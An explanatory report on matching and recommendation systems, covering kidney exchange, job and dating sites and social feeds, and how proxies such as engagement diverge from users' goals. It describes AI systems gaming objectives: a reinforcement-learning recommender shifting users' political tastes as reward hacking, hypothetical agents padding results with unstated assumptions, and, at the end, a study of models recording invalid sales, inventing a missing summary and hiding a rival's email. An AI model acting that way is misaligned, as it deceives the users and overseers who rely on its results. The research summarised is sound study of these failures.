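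Another approach is to find out sooner which transplants are possible. In experiments that included real UNOS data, *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) found that checking about ten potential transplants before the software chose its plan more than doubled the total weight of the final match. This approach is easier to adopt where law or policy fixes the matching rule, because the exchange could keep that rule.

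Exchanges can also repair a plan after a failure, if their rules allow it. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022) selects the first plan with such repairs in mind. The simplest repair, which *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) calls internal recourse, is to carry out a smaller swap contained in the one that failed. This can change which plan is best. Suppose two of the pairs in a three-way swap could also swap directly. With q = 0.3, allowing this repair raises the three-way plan's expected number of transplants from 0.08 to 0.24, more than the 0.18 from planning the two-way swap alone.

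Taking failure into account could harm the patients who are hardest to match, because their transplants are the most likely to fall through. Dickerson and colleagues found that their method can increase both the total number of transplants and the number for these patients, but an exchange would need to check that this holds for its own pool. An employment service that maximised total expected hires would need to check for similar harm to people whose chances are poor with every employer.

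## Learning from behaviour, and combining it with what users say

The French job seekers responded better to lists that drew on past applications and hires than to lists built from their own criteria. Many commercial systems go further and rank mainly by predicted behaviour, such as clicks, messages or time spent. Users then don't have to put a number on what they want, but the system optimises a new proxy, which can differ from the user's goal in ways that stated criteria do not.

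### The inversion problem

A click records what a user did, but matching them well requires knowing what would benefit them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) calls a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, that is missing from the data and has to be inferred backwards from behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's crew measures only how long a sound takes to return, and needs a physical model of how sound travels through water to turn that time into a distance. More echoes would not replace the model. Likewise, more clicks improve predictions of clicks, but inferring what people want also requires a theory of why they click.

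Their invented example is a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it, so it never runs out of milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to eat fewer by buying small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large ones, which leaves the owner worse off even though it predicts very well what the owner will eat.

Weak self-control is one of several causes. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences (what people choose among the options they notice) from considered preferences (what they would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control). On a job site, missing information may matter most, as when Odile's advertisement left out the evening shifts.

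Models that learn from experts have the same problem. A hiring model trained on recruiters' past decisions predicts what a recruiter would decide, even when that recruiter is tired or biased. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25 percent more common at the end of a shift. They know of no algorithm trained on doctors' judgements that corrects for fatigue.

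Their main real-world evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States, or another religion in India, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users valued these posts about as much as posts from friends in their own group. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to people scrolling through a feed almost automatically but thinking before they add a friend. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This suggests that a job site should learn more from a completed application than from a click.

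### Two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the self-control part of the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and counts only the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. They wrote it for feeds of posts, but it also fits a dating app where members look at one profile after another.

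After each profile, the member moves on to the next one on impulse with probability p. Otherwise, her thoughtful self decides whether to stop. Each profile is worth v to her on average until she loses interest, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Viewing each profile also takes time she could have spent on something worth W to her.

She is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) profiles and gains v − W from each. Impulse then carries her through another p/(1 − p) profiles on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Therefore

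average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She does not open the app if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.6, and the operator tries two changes to the app.

| Version of the app | q | p | Average session (profiles) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Profiles hold her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
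| Profiles are harder to stop looking at | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

Either change raises session length from 5 to 8, so an operator who measures only session length cannot tell them apart, even though one increases the user's benefit by more than half and the other eliminates it. If p rises any further, she deletes the app, and the long rise in engagement ends without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gets no benefit.

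More tempting content may also be more valuable, so it is not always worse for the user. If v in the original app rises by 0.8 times p, the member's benefit increases from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and the average session lengthens from 5 profiles to 6. Beyond that, her benefit falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.87, when she looks at more than 11 profiles per session. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only until p reaches 0.5, and session lengths do not show where that point is.

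The operator in this model wants only to make users happy, but causes harm by assuming that people want whatever they do. An independent browser extension that ranked content by past activity would have the same flaw. The model counts idle scrolling as a pure loss, which is a value judgement that someone who enjoys it might dispute. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that nobody can measure a person's true preferences, by which they mean what the person would choose if they chose deliberately.

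### A recommender that knows a user's weaknesses

Knowing the user better does not solve the problem if the objective stays the same. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Gorman and Armstrong simulate a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that people may enjoy, such as its genre, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. The chance that the user finishes a video is e^(−a−b), where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the squared distance between the video and the user's weaknesses.

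A recommender that started out knowing only the user's weaknesses got videos watched about as often as one that started out knowing only the user's tastes. The formula guarantees this because it treats a and b identically, so the result is not evidence that cliff-hangers work as well as a good story in real life. It does show that the share of videos watched is not enough to tell which of the two a recommender relies on.

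A recommender that knew both got users to finish about 77 percent of its videos. Another always chose the video closest to the user's tastes, and users finished only about 46 percent. Gorman and Armstrong scored the benefit to users as 10 − 100a points for each video watched and zero for doing something else. Users lost an average of 2.4 points per recommendation with the first recommender, which knew their tastes perfectly but used that knowledge only to get videos watched. They gained an average of about 3 points with the second.

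Whether the result is negative depends on the value assumed for users' other activities. If a watched video earned 15 − 100a points, the same choices would give users about 1.5 points with the first recommender and 5.3 with the second. The recommender that maximises viewing would then benefit users, but far less than it could.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far engagement differs from stated wishes on a real platform. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The algorithm ranked posts by the chance that the user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts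 from accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the latest posts, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
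| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But users said the posts it chose were barely better overall, and that the political ones were worse.

The researchers then ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by how much the person wanted to see them and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one made by Twitter's algorithm. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. The selection also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted posts by choosing the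 less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

These results are only a rough guide to what a platform could achieve. The researchers could choose from only 20 posts per person, about half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement. They also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. But the one-sidedness may be real. Although ranking by stated preferences increased exposure to friends of another race or religion in the Facebook audit, Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex, in which case asking them will not remove the bias.

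*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, points to a possible cause of the gap. It studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024, comparing the values they said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those accounts' posts correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

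People's likes and reposts mostly fitted their values, but their replies did so much less, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. X's algorithm may therefore learn to show people posts they argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

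### Adding signals together

Feeds usually combine such predictions in a weighted score, much as the French employment service combines stated criteria. If a reply counts as much as 27 likes, a post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.254. A more provocative post, with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.32 and ranks higher, even though it would get only a quarter as many likes.

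There is no agreed way to set these weights, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Participants generally found that actions requiring more effort, such as writing a long comment, better predict whether a user will keep coming back. This finding shouldn't be applied too widely, since a reply on X takes more effort than a like but seems to be a worse sign of what people value.

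Adding more signals helps only if at least one of them reflects what the others miss. Odile may click on the shift-work post, save it and apply for it before she learns about the evening shifts, and no weighting of those three signals can correct the error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly argue that an algorithm gains nothing from balancing several objectives if none of them measures the real goal. They do see a use for comparing signals, because if people often click on a type of content but rarely finish it, the clicks may be impulsive.

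Platforms can add new information by asking users afterwards. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether a post was worth their time. Few users answer, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would say. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. By the formula used above for vacancies, the item with the highest prediction among 1,000 would get an answer about 0.65 standard deviations better than average.

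"Worth your time" is a low standard, and platforms find it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. Answers vary with the question's wording, so an operator can look for a question that supports a change it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

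Even so, surveys can improve a ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In a 2022 analysis, the company used signals such as users closing a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and cut the prevalence of inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10 percent. Such changes need not reduce engagement. In a study by Piccardi and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

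### Outcomes that take months

Some effects appear only after a standard test has ended, so the test can favour the wrong version. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms usually test a new feature for a week or two before launch. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month and less active after two years.

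A job site or dating site could go further and optimise for whether a job or relationship lasts. This is much closer to Odile's intended goal, but such outcomes are rare and take a long time to observe. Suppose a site wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement, by the usual statistical standard. If 4 percent of recommendations lead to a click, it needs about 10,000 recommendations in each group. If one in 10,000 leads to a hire, as in the second French trial, it needs about four million. If only half of those hires last a year, detecting an improvement in lasting hires takes about eight million recommendations in each group and a year's wait.

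Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest a cheaper approach, collecting the expensive information from a small sample and using it to interpret the plentiful data. A job site could ask a few thousand people, one year after they were hired, whether they would take the job again, and find out which early signs predicted a yes. The answers might show that parents often regret taking jobs whose advertisements did not mention working hours. The site would then have reason to ask every employer about hours.

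The prediction is still a proxy, and it can become less accurate once the site optimises for it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes predicting survey answers as an emerging way to align recommenders with human values, but says that operators must keep checking the predictions against real answers. A match can also last without being good. Someone may stay in a bad job because she cannot afford to leave, so a site should ask people about their jobs as well as count how many months they stay.

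Stray, Halevy and colleagues also see promise in reinforcement learning that plans a whole sequence of recommendations, whereas most current systems predict only the next response. They warn that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. Training also usually relies on records of how people responded to an older system. A system that plans ahead has more opportunity to change what its users want, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it becomes difficult to tell whether the system has changed its users' preferences or learned more about them.

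### Who decides what to measure

Someone still has to decide which outcomes count. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues find that when companies notice a problem, such as clickbait, they usually train a model to detect it and adjust the ranking. This often works, but it deals with one problem at a time and favours the problems that designers notice. It can also create new problems. Optimising for time spent in an app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive.

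They propose four alternatives: better measures of well-being, involving the people affected in the design, learning users' values through continuing interaction, and asking users for considered judgements. To get considered judgements, a service could show users a summary of the past month's recommendations, give them time to reflect, and ask how well the recommendations matched their goals. A dating site could do the same with a month of conversations and dates.

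Their example of shared design is a matching system for a volunteer service that delivers donated food. The system had to decide which driver should take which donation to which recipient. Donors, drivers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities, including how to trade efficiency against equity. A Borda count then combined the models' rankings, giving an option more points the higher each model ranked it. The designers reported that the new algorithm distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. This approach suits a service whose users can meet and agree on a purpose, but it would be harder to apply to millions of strangers.

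Giving individual users more settings is easier, but few people use them. According to figures from Meta, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default. The operator's default therefore determines much of what users get, even when they can change it.

### When the operator gains from a longer search

The two-selves model assumes a well-meaning operator, but a real operator also needs revenue. Social media companies earn it from advertising, so *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes their goal as keeping users entertained to maximise platform use and exposure to advertisements. Many also measure retention, which is whether people keep coming back. For a feed, retention is at least some evidence that people find it worthwhile. On a dating or job site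 it can mean the opposite, because someone who still logs in every day after a year has probably not found a partner or a job.

Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulates a similar conflict. People in the simulation either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. They keep contacts who cooperate and try to replace those who cheat, and a recommender suggests the replacements. Carvalho counts each replacement as engagement. Of the several simple recommendation rules tested, always recommending cheats produced the most engagement and always recommending cooperators produced the least, because people with good contacts stop looking. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally led to worse outcomes than those trained to increase cooperation.

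Whether a dating service loses money by making better matches depends on why its members leave. Suppose it charges €20 a month, and 5 percent of members find a partner and leave each month. If nobody leaves for any other reason, the average member stays for 20 months and pays €400. If better matching doubles the rate to 10 percent, revenue per member falls to €200.

Now suppose another 15 percent give up in disappointment each month. The average member of the original service stays for only five months and pays €100. If better matching doubles the success rate and cuts the share who give up each month to 8 percent, the average member stays slightly longer and pays €111. The share who eventually find a partner rises from 25 to 56 percent, so the service and its members both gain. The conflict is therefore worst where members are patient or have no alternative. In Carvalho's simulation, competition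 between recommenders generally left people better off than a single recommender that maximised engagement.

How a service charges also matters. A job board that charges employers for each application earns money even when Odile applies for posts she has no chance of getting. If it charged for each hire, it would have a reason not to send her to those posts, but no reason to care whether she stayed in the job she got. A fee due only after six months in the job would bring the board's interests closer to hers, but it would also give the board a reason to neglect job seekers who are hard to place.

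## When users and candidates change in response to the score

A match score can rise without the matches improving. A job site can change what a user asks for until the available vacancies fit, or employers and applicants can change how they present themselves until they fit the criteria. Either can happen even if the criteria were sound when the user entered them.

### Recommenders that make people easier to please

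Unlike a recommender that predicts only the next click, one trained by reinforcement learning to collect as many clicks as possible over a month can score higher by changing the user's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This is a form of reward hacking, and it can happen without any designer intending to manipulate anyone.

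In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, and earns a point for each click. For each post, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users starts with a set chance of clicking on each kind of post. For the "strong left" user, the chance is 40 percent for left-wing posts and 10 percent for the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts later, up to a limit of 75 percent. This rule is loosely based on research into polarisation.

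Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by a fifth (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Four right-wing posts followed by 26 left-wing ones would get about 20, because four right-wing posts are enough to reach the limit.

The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the other side, which the user seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed posts from the user's own side, which drew clicks. It treated partisan users who were not in its training the same way. For the centrist user, whom the rule did not affect, it recommended what that user already liked.

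A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for ten posts and then kept using the one that had done best, earned similar rewards. An operator would therefore have lost little by avoiding the manipulation, yet repeated training kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so their result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

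On a job site, the equivalent might be showing Odile a week of vacancies 90 minutes away, until an hour's journey looks reasonable and she raises her limit. Far more vacancies would then meet her criteria, and the average score would rise even though no new jobs had been added.

### Penalising changes in taste

One possible remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's tastes predicts, not for actual clicks. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing her tastes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a fixed model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics for her own reasons would still get few political posts.

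Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to allow for such changes. They compare the tastes that a recommender produces with two reference points. One is the tastes users had at the start. The other is the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The recommender's objective then becomes

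engagement by current tastes + engagement by starting tastes + engagement by tastes under random recommendations.

The last two terms estimate how much the user would have valued the same items if the recommender had not changed her. Each term can have its own weight, but all three had equal weight in the experiments.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. A user values an item most when it points the same way as her taste, and an item that points the opposite way has negative value. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect future recommendations to satisfy. They also choose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The table shows total engagement over a session, judged by each set of tastes.

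| Recommender trained for | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-run engagement did best by the usual measure, but users would have found its choices worthless before their tastes changed. A recommender that looked only one step ahead also changed users' tastes, though less. The penalty prevented most of this change. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 percent, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

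The penalised recommender was bound to do well on the two added measures, since it was trained on them. Real operators face a harder problem because they cannot observe users' tastes and must estimate them. The researchers therefore trained a model only on records of what users had been shown and what they chose, then used it to train new recommenders and predict their effects. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but badly understated the harm from the unpenalised one, estimating its three-part total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

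A job site could use a simple version of this method by scoring each week's recommendations against both Odile's original criteria and her current ones, and looking into any case where the fit with the new criteria rose while the fit with the old ones fell. Odile may have raised her commute limit for a reason unrelated to the recommendations, such as buying a car. To estimate how often this happens, the site could show a small group of job seekers vacancies picked at random from their occupation. If 5 percent of that group raise their limit in a month and 20 percent of everyone else do, the recommendations probably account for most of the difference.

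Even then, the change may be good for Odile. She might learn from the site that schools employ payroll clerks and come to prefer working for one. A penalty on every change that random recommendations would not have caused would make the site less likely to show her those jobs. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because their method marks some changes as safe and all others as suspect.

### OkCupid's false match scores

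A score can also influence people just by being displayed. The dating site OkCupid shows members a match percentage based on their stated criteria. Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* that members answer questions, say which answers they want from a partner, and rate each question's importance. "A little important" counts for 1 point, "somewhat important" for 10, "very important" for 50 and "mandatory" for 250. The site calculates the share of each person's points that the other's answers earn, then takes the geometric mean of the two shares. If Bob's answers earn 90 percent of Alice's points and hers earn 40 percent of his, they are a 60 percent match.

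OkCupid pairs with high match percentages had more successful conversations. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the company's blog, Rudder (2014) describes a worry that this happened only because the site told people they were compatible. OkCupid therefore showed some pairs a false percentage. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* reports how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages, the company's test of a real conversation.

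| True match | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

When members see true match percentages, a first message leads to a conversation 20 percent of the time in a 90 percent match and 10 percent of the time in a 30 percent match. Among pairs who saw the same number, real compatibility made a difference of only three to six points. The displayed number accounts for the rest of the ten-point gap, so an analyst who credited the algorithm with all of it would overstate how well the algorithm identifies compatible pairs.

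According to Malysz, the false score also made poorly matched people slightly more likely to send a first message, raising the chance from 14.2 to 16.9 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages shows that the false score roughly doubled the chance of a conversation, from 1.4 to 2.9 percent.

Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works as well as the truth. That holds only for the first four messages, as The Society Pages, a sociology site, also pointed out. People may persist with a supposed 90 percent match because they trust the site, not because they like the person. One member commented under Rudder's post that she had spent two hours talking to such matches on dates, although they bored her, hoping things would improve.

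The test matters for any system that learns from its own results. If a job site puts a "92% match" badge on a vacancy, the badge will attract applications, and a model trained on those applications will treat them as evidence that the vacancy was a good match. OkCupid gave its participants the correct percentages only after the experiment, but an operator can measure this effect without deceiving anyone, by hiding the score from a random sample of users and comparing what they do with what other users do.

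### Candidates who write to the criteria

Employers and applicants also respond to a score, and they can do so as soon as they guess what it rewards. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification. In the simplest case, a candidate can change one feature that the system looks at. If the change costs c, raises the chance of being selected by Δp, and selection is worth V, the candidate will make the change when

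Δp × V > c.

Suppose that a well-tailored cover letter raises a freelancer's chance of getting a €200 job by five percentage points, so it is worth €10. Writing it takes €5 worth of time for a freelancer who understands the job and €15 worth for one who doesn't. Only the first will write it, so the employer can infer that the sender understands the job, even if the letter's contents are of no use. The economist Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973. They work because they are easier to produce for the people the employer wants. If a language model now writes the letter for a few cents, both freelancers will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell which of them understands the job.

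Tightening the criterion helps only partly, because it also excludes qualified applicants who do not game it. Suppose a screen passes résumés that score at least 70, and anyone can add ten points by copying phrases from the advertisement. People who deserve a 60 now pass. The employer can raise the cut-off to 80, but an applicant who deserves a 75 and describes her work in her own words will then fail. The stricter screen selects the right people only if every applicant copies the phrases.

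### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best evidence on what happens when tailoring becomes easy comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to grade how closely each proposal addressed the job, on a scale from 0 to 18.

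Before ChatGPT came out, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was informative because it took effort. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully. The average application took only about a minute and a half.

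By spring and summer 2024, a one standard deviation increase in score was worth only about $15. Because scores had also spread out, the value of a single point fell even further, from about $9 to $3. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took the least time were the most tailored. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Ratings and work history could not replace the proposals, because everything else that employers could see about a worker explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More able workers also tended to need higher pay,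 so they were hired less often when employers chose mainly by price.

People often remember these hiring figures, but they come from a simulation. They also likely overstate the change so far, because employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight. The simulated loss to the market as a whole was only about 1 percent, because employers paid the weaker workers they hired less and workers no longer spent time on proposals.

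Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after the same site introduced its AI tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers who gained access with those who did not. Using the tool made letters about 1.3 standard deviations more tailored and most helped the workers who had previously tailored their letters least. Access also seemed to raise the chance of an employer getting in touch by about 5 percent, but that estimate did not hold up under further checks.

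Across the market, the correlation between tailoring a letter and being contacted fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell these from letters written with it, so people who still wrote their own no longer benefited from doing so. Employers with recent hiring experience discounted the letters most.

Employers then relied more on reputation scores, which summarise a worker's record on the site and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and being contacted rose by 22 percent. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. This suggests employers adapted fairly well, at least in the first five months. The researchers could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released a month earlier.

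### Screening models that prefer their own writing

When a language model also reads the applications, the choice of writing tool can affect the outcome regardless of the quality of the writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. The same models then chose between versions. After the researchers controlled for quality, most of the larger models still strongly favored their own versions over the human originals. The measured bias ranged from 67 to 82 percent.

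In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, so a payroll clerk like Odile would be at a disadvantage if she wrote her own. Models were less consistent in favouring their own writing over another model's. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own versions over those of two rivals, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference.

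The tests used models from 2024, and the size of the bias may be different in current ones. As long as any bias remains, applicants will have an incentive to exploit it. An applicant who learns which model an employer uses can have that model rewrite their résumé at almost no cost. The rewrite doesn't have to change any facts, so an employer who checks every claim would find nothing wrong.

Xu and colleagues tried two simple fixes. They told the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its content, and they combined its votes with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent. Extracting the facts from each résumé into a fixed form before scoring might reduce it further, since little of the style would remain, but the employer would again face the problems of fixed forms.

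### Providers who leave

Some employers and candidates respond to a matching system by leaving it. *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, gives an example with eight users and two content creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves. If the recommender sends everyone to the closest creator, the second one leaves after the first period, and three users are left with content that suits them poorly. If it instead sends the second creator one of the five users who only slightly prefers the first, both creators stay.

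As an invented example, suppose each user gets 10 points from the closer creator. The three users who lose their closer creator get 4 from the other, and the nearly indifferent user gets 9 from her second choice. Sending everyone to the closest creator yields 80 points in the first period and 62 in each later one. Moving the nearly indifferent user to her second choice yields 79 in every period. Over twelve periods, the first policy totals 762 points and the second 948, but a one-period test would favour the first.

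The same could happen on a job site if a small local firm stops advertising there because it never appears near the top of anyone's list. On a dating site, members who get no messages may close their accounts. Crowding wastes applications on posts that are already taken, but these departures remove options that later improvements in the ranking cannot bring back.

The remedy leaves the user who gets her second choice slightly worse off to benefit other users, and it takes away part of the first creator's audience. A site that promised each person her best match would break that promise if it adopted this remedy. Boutilier and colleagues also note that their example assumes the recommender knows everyone's preferences and how creators will behave. In practice, a creator who knew that the site protected struggling ones would have a reason to exaggerate how likely it was to leave.

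### Real improvement and signals that are hard to fake

Not all adaptation is gaming. Hill points out in *Gaming the System* that an applicant can meet a rule either by distorting a feature or by actually acquiring the credential. If Odile takes a course in payroll software because employers filter on it, and the course makes her better at the job, the filter has done some good. Likewise, if the site started scoring working hours and employers responded by offering regular shifts, the score would improve the jobs themselves.

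Whether people respond to a criterion by meeting it or by merely claiming to meet it depends largely on which is easier. An employer can advertise "regular hours" without offering them, so scoring the claim would mostly lead more employers to make it. If the site asked recent hires what shifts they had worked and corrected the advertisement accordingly, an employer with irregular hours would find it easier to change the shifts, or admit to them, than to maintain the false claim.

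Help with writing can also make applications more accurate. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which software that corrected applicants' writing helped them get hired, and employers were no less satisfied. Poor writing may have kept employers from recognizing good workers. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer editing their AI drafts got more offers, which suggests that employers can still detect some of the effort applicants make.

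Employers can also use evidence that a language model cannot produce, such as a supervised test, a short paid trial or a diploma confirmed by the university. Reputation is similar evidence because earning it takes many completed jobs, but relying on it shuts out people who have not had the chance to earn any. On Freelancer.com, workers who had never been hired sent 13 percent of applications before ChatGPT and 21 percent afterwards, so employers began to rely on work history when more of the applications came from people without any.

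A signal must also be easier for suitable candidates to send than for unsuitable ones. A €50 application fee would discourage careless applicants, but it would also discourage poor ones, whatever their ability. Limiting the number of applications avoids part of this problem. If Odile could send only six a month, each would show that she preferred that post to others she could have tried, even if a writing tool drafted it. Freelancer.com gives its free members six bids a month but sells a hundred for $8.95, which weakens the signal for anyone willing to pay.

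## Language-model agents that search, screen and match on instruction

Odile could not tell the job site about her son because its form had no field for working hours. With an agent built on a language model, she can write that she needs a payroll job paying at least €2,200, no more than 40 minutes away, and that she collects her son from school at half past four. The model can infer from common knowledge that she can't work evenings, without anyone programming a rule about schools and shifts. It can also tell that a "wages administrator" is a payroll clerk, and if an advertisement doesn't mention hours, it can write to the employer and ask.

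This deals with several causes of bad matches, but it introduces others. The agent fills gaps with assumptions that Odile may never see and that differ between models. It may also satisfy the wording of her request without meeting her intent. If she asks for ten suitable posts and only six exist, it could reach ten by assuming that the jobs in four vague advertisements have office hours. And because an agent can act, it may already have sent applications or spent money by the time she discovers a mistake.

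### How often models game their instructions

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured specification gaming in models carrying out tasks rather than in training. They built eight settings, three of which involve coding. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as sales the customer has not yet confirmed. In a data-entry setting, one of the articles the model has to summarise is missing, and the model games the task if it invents a summary that passes a format check. In another setting, the model decides which emails its user should read, including one that recommends a rival email assistant. The researchers compared how often models hid that email with how often they hid a similar one about a different kind of assistant.

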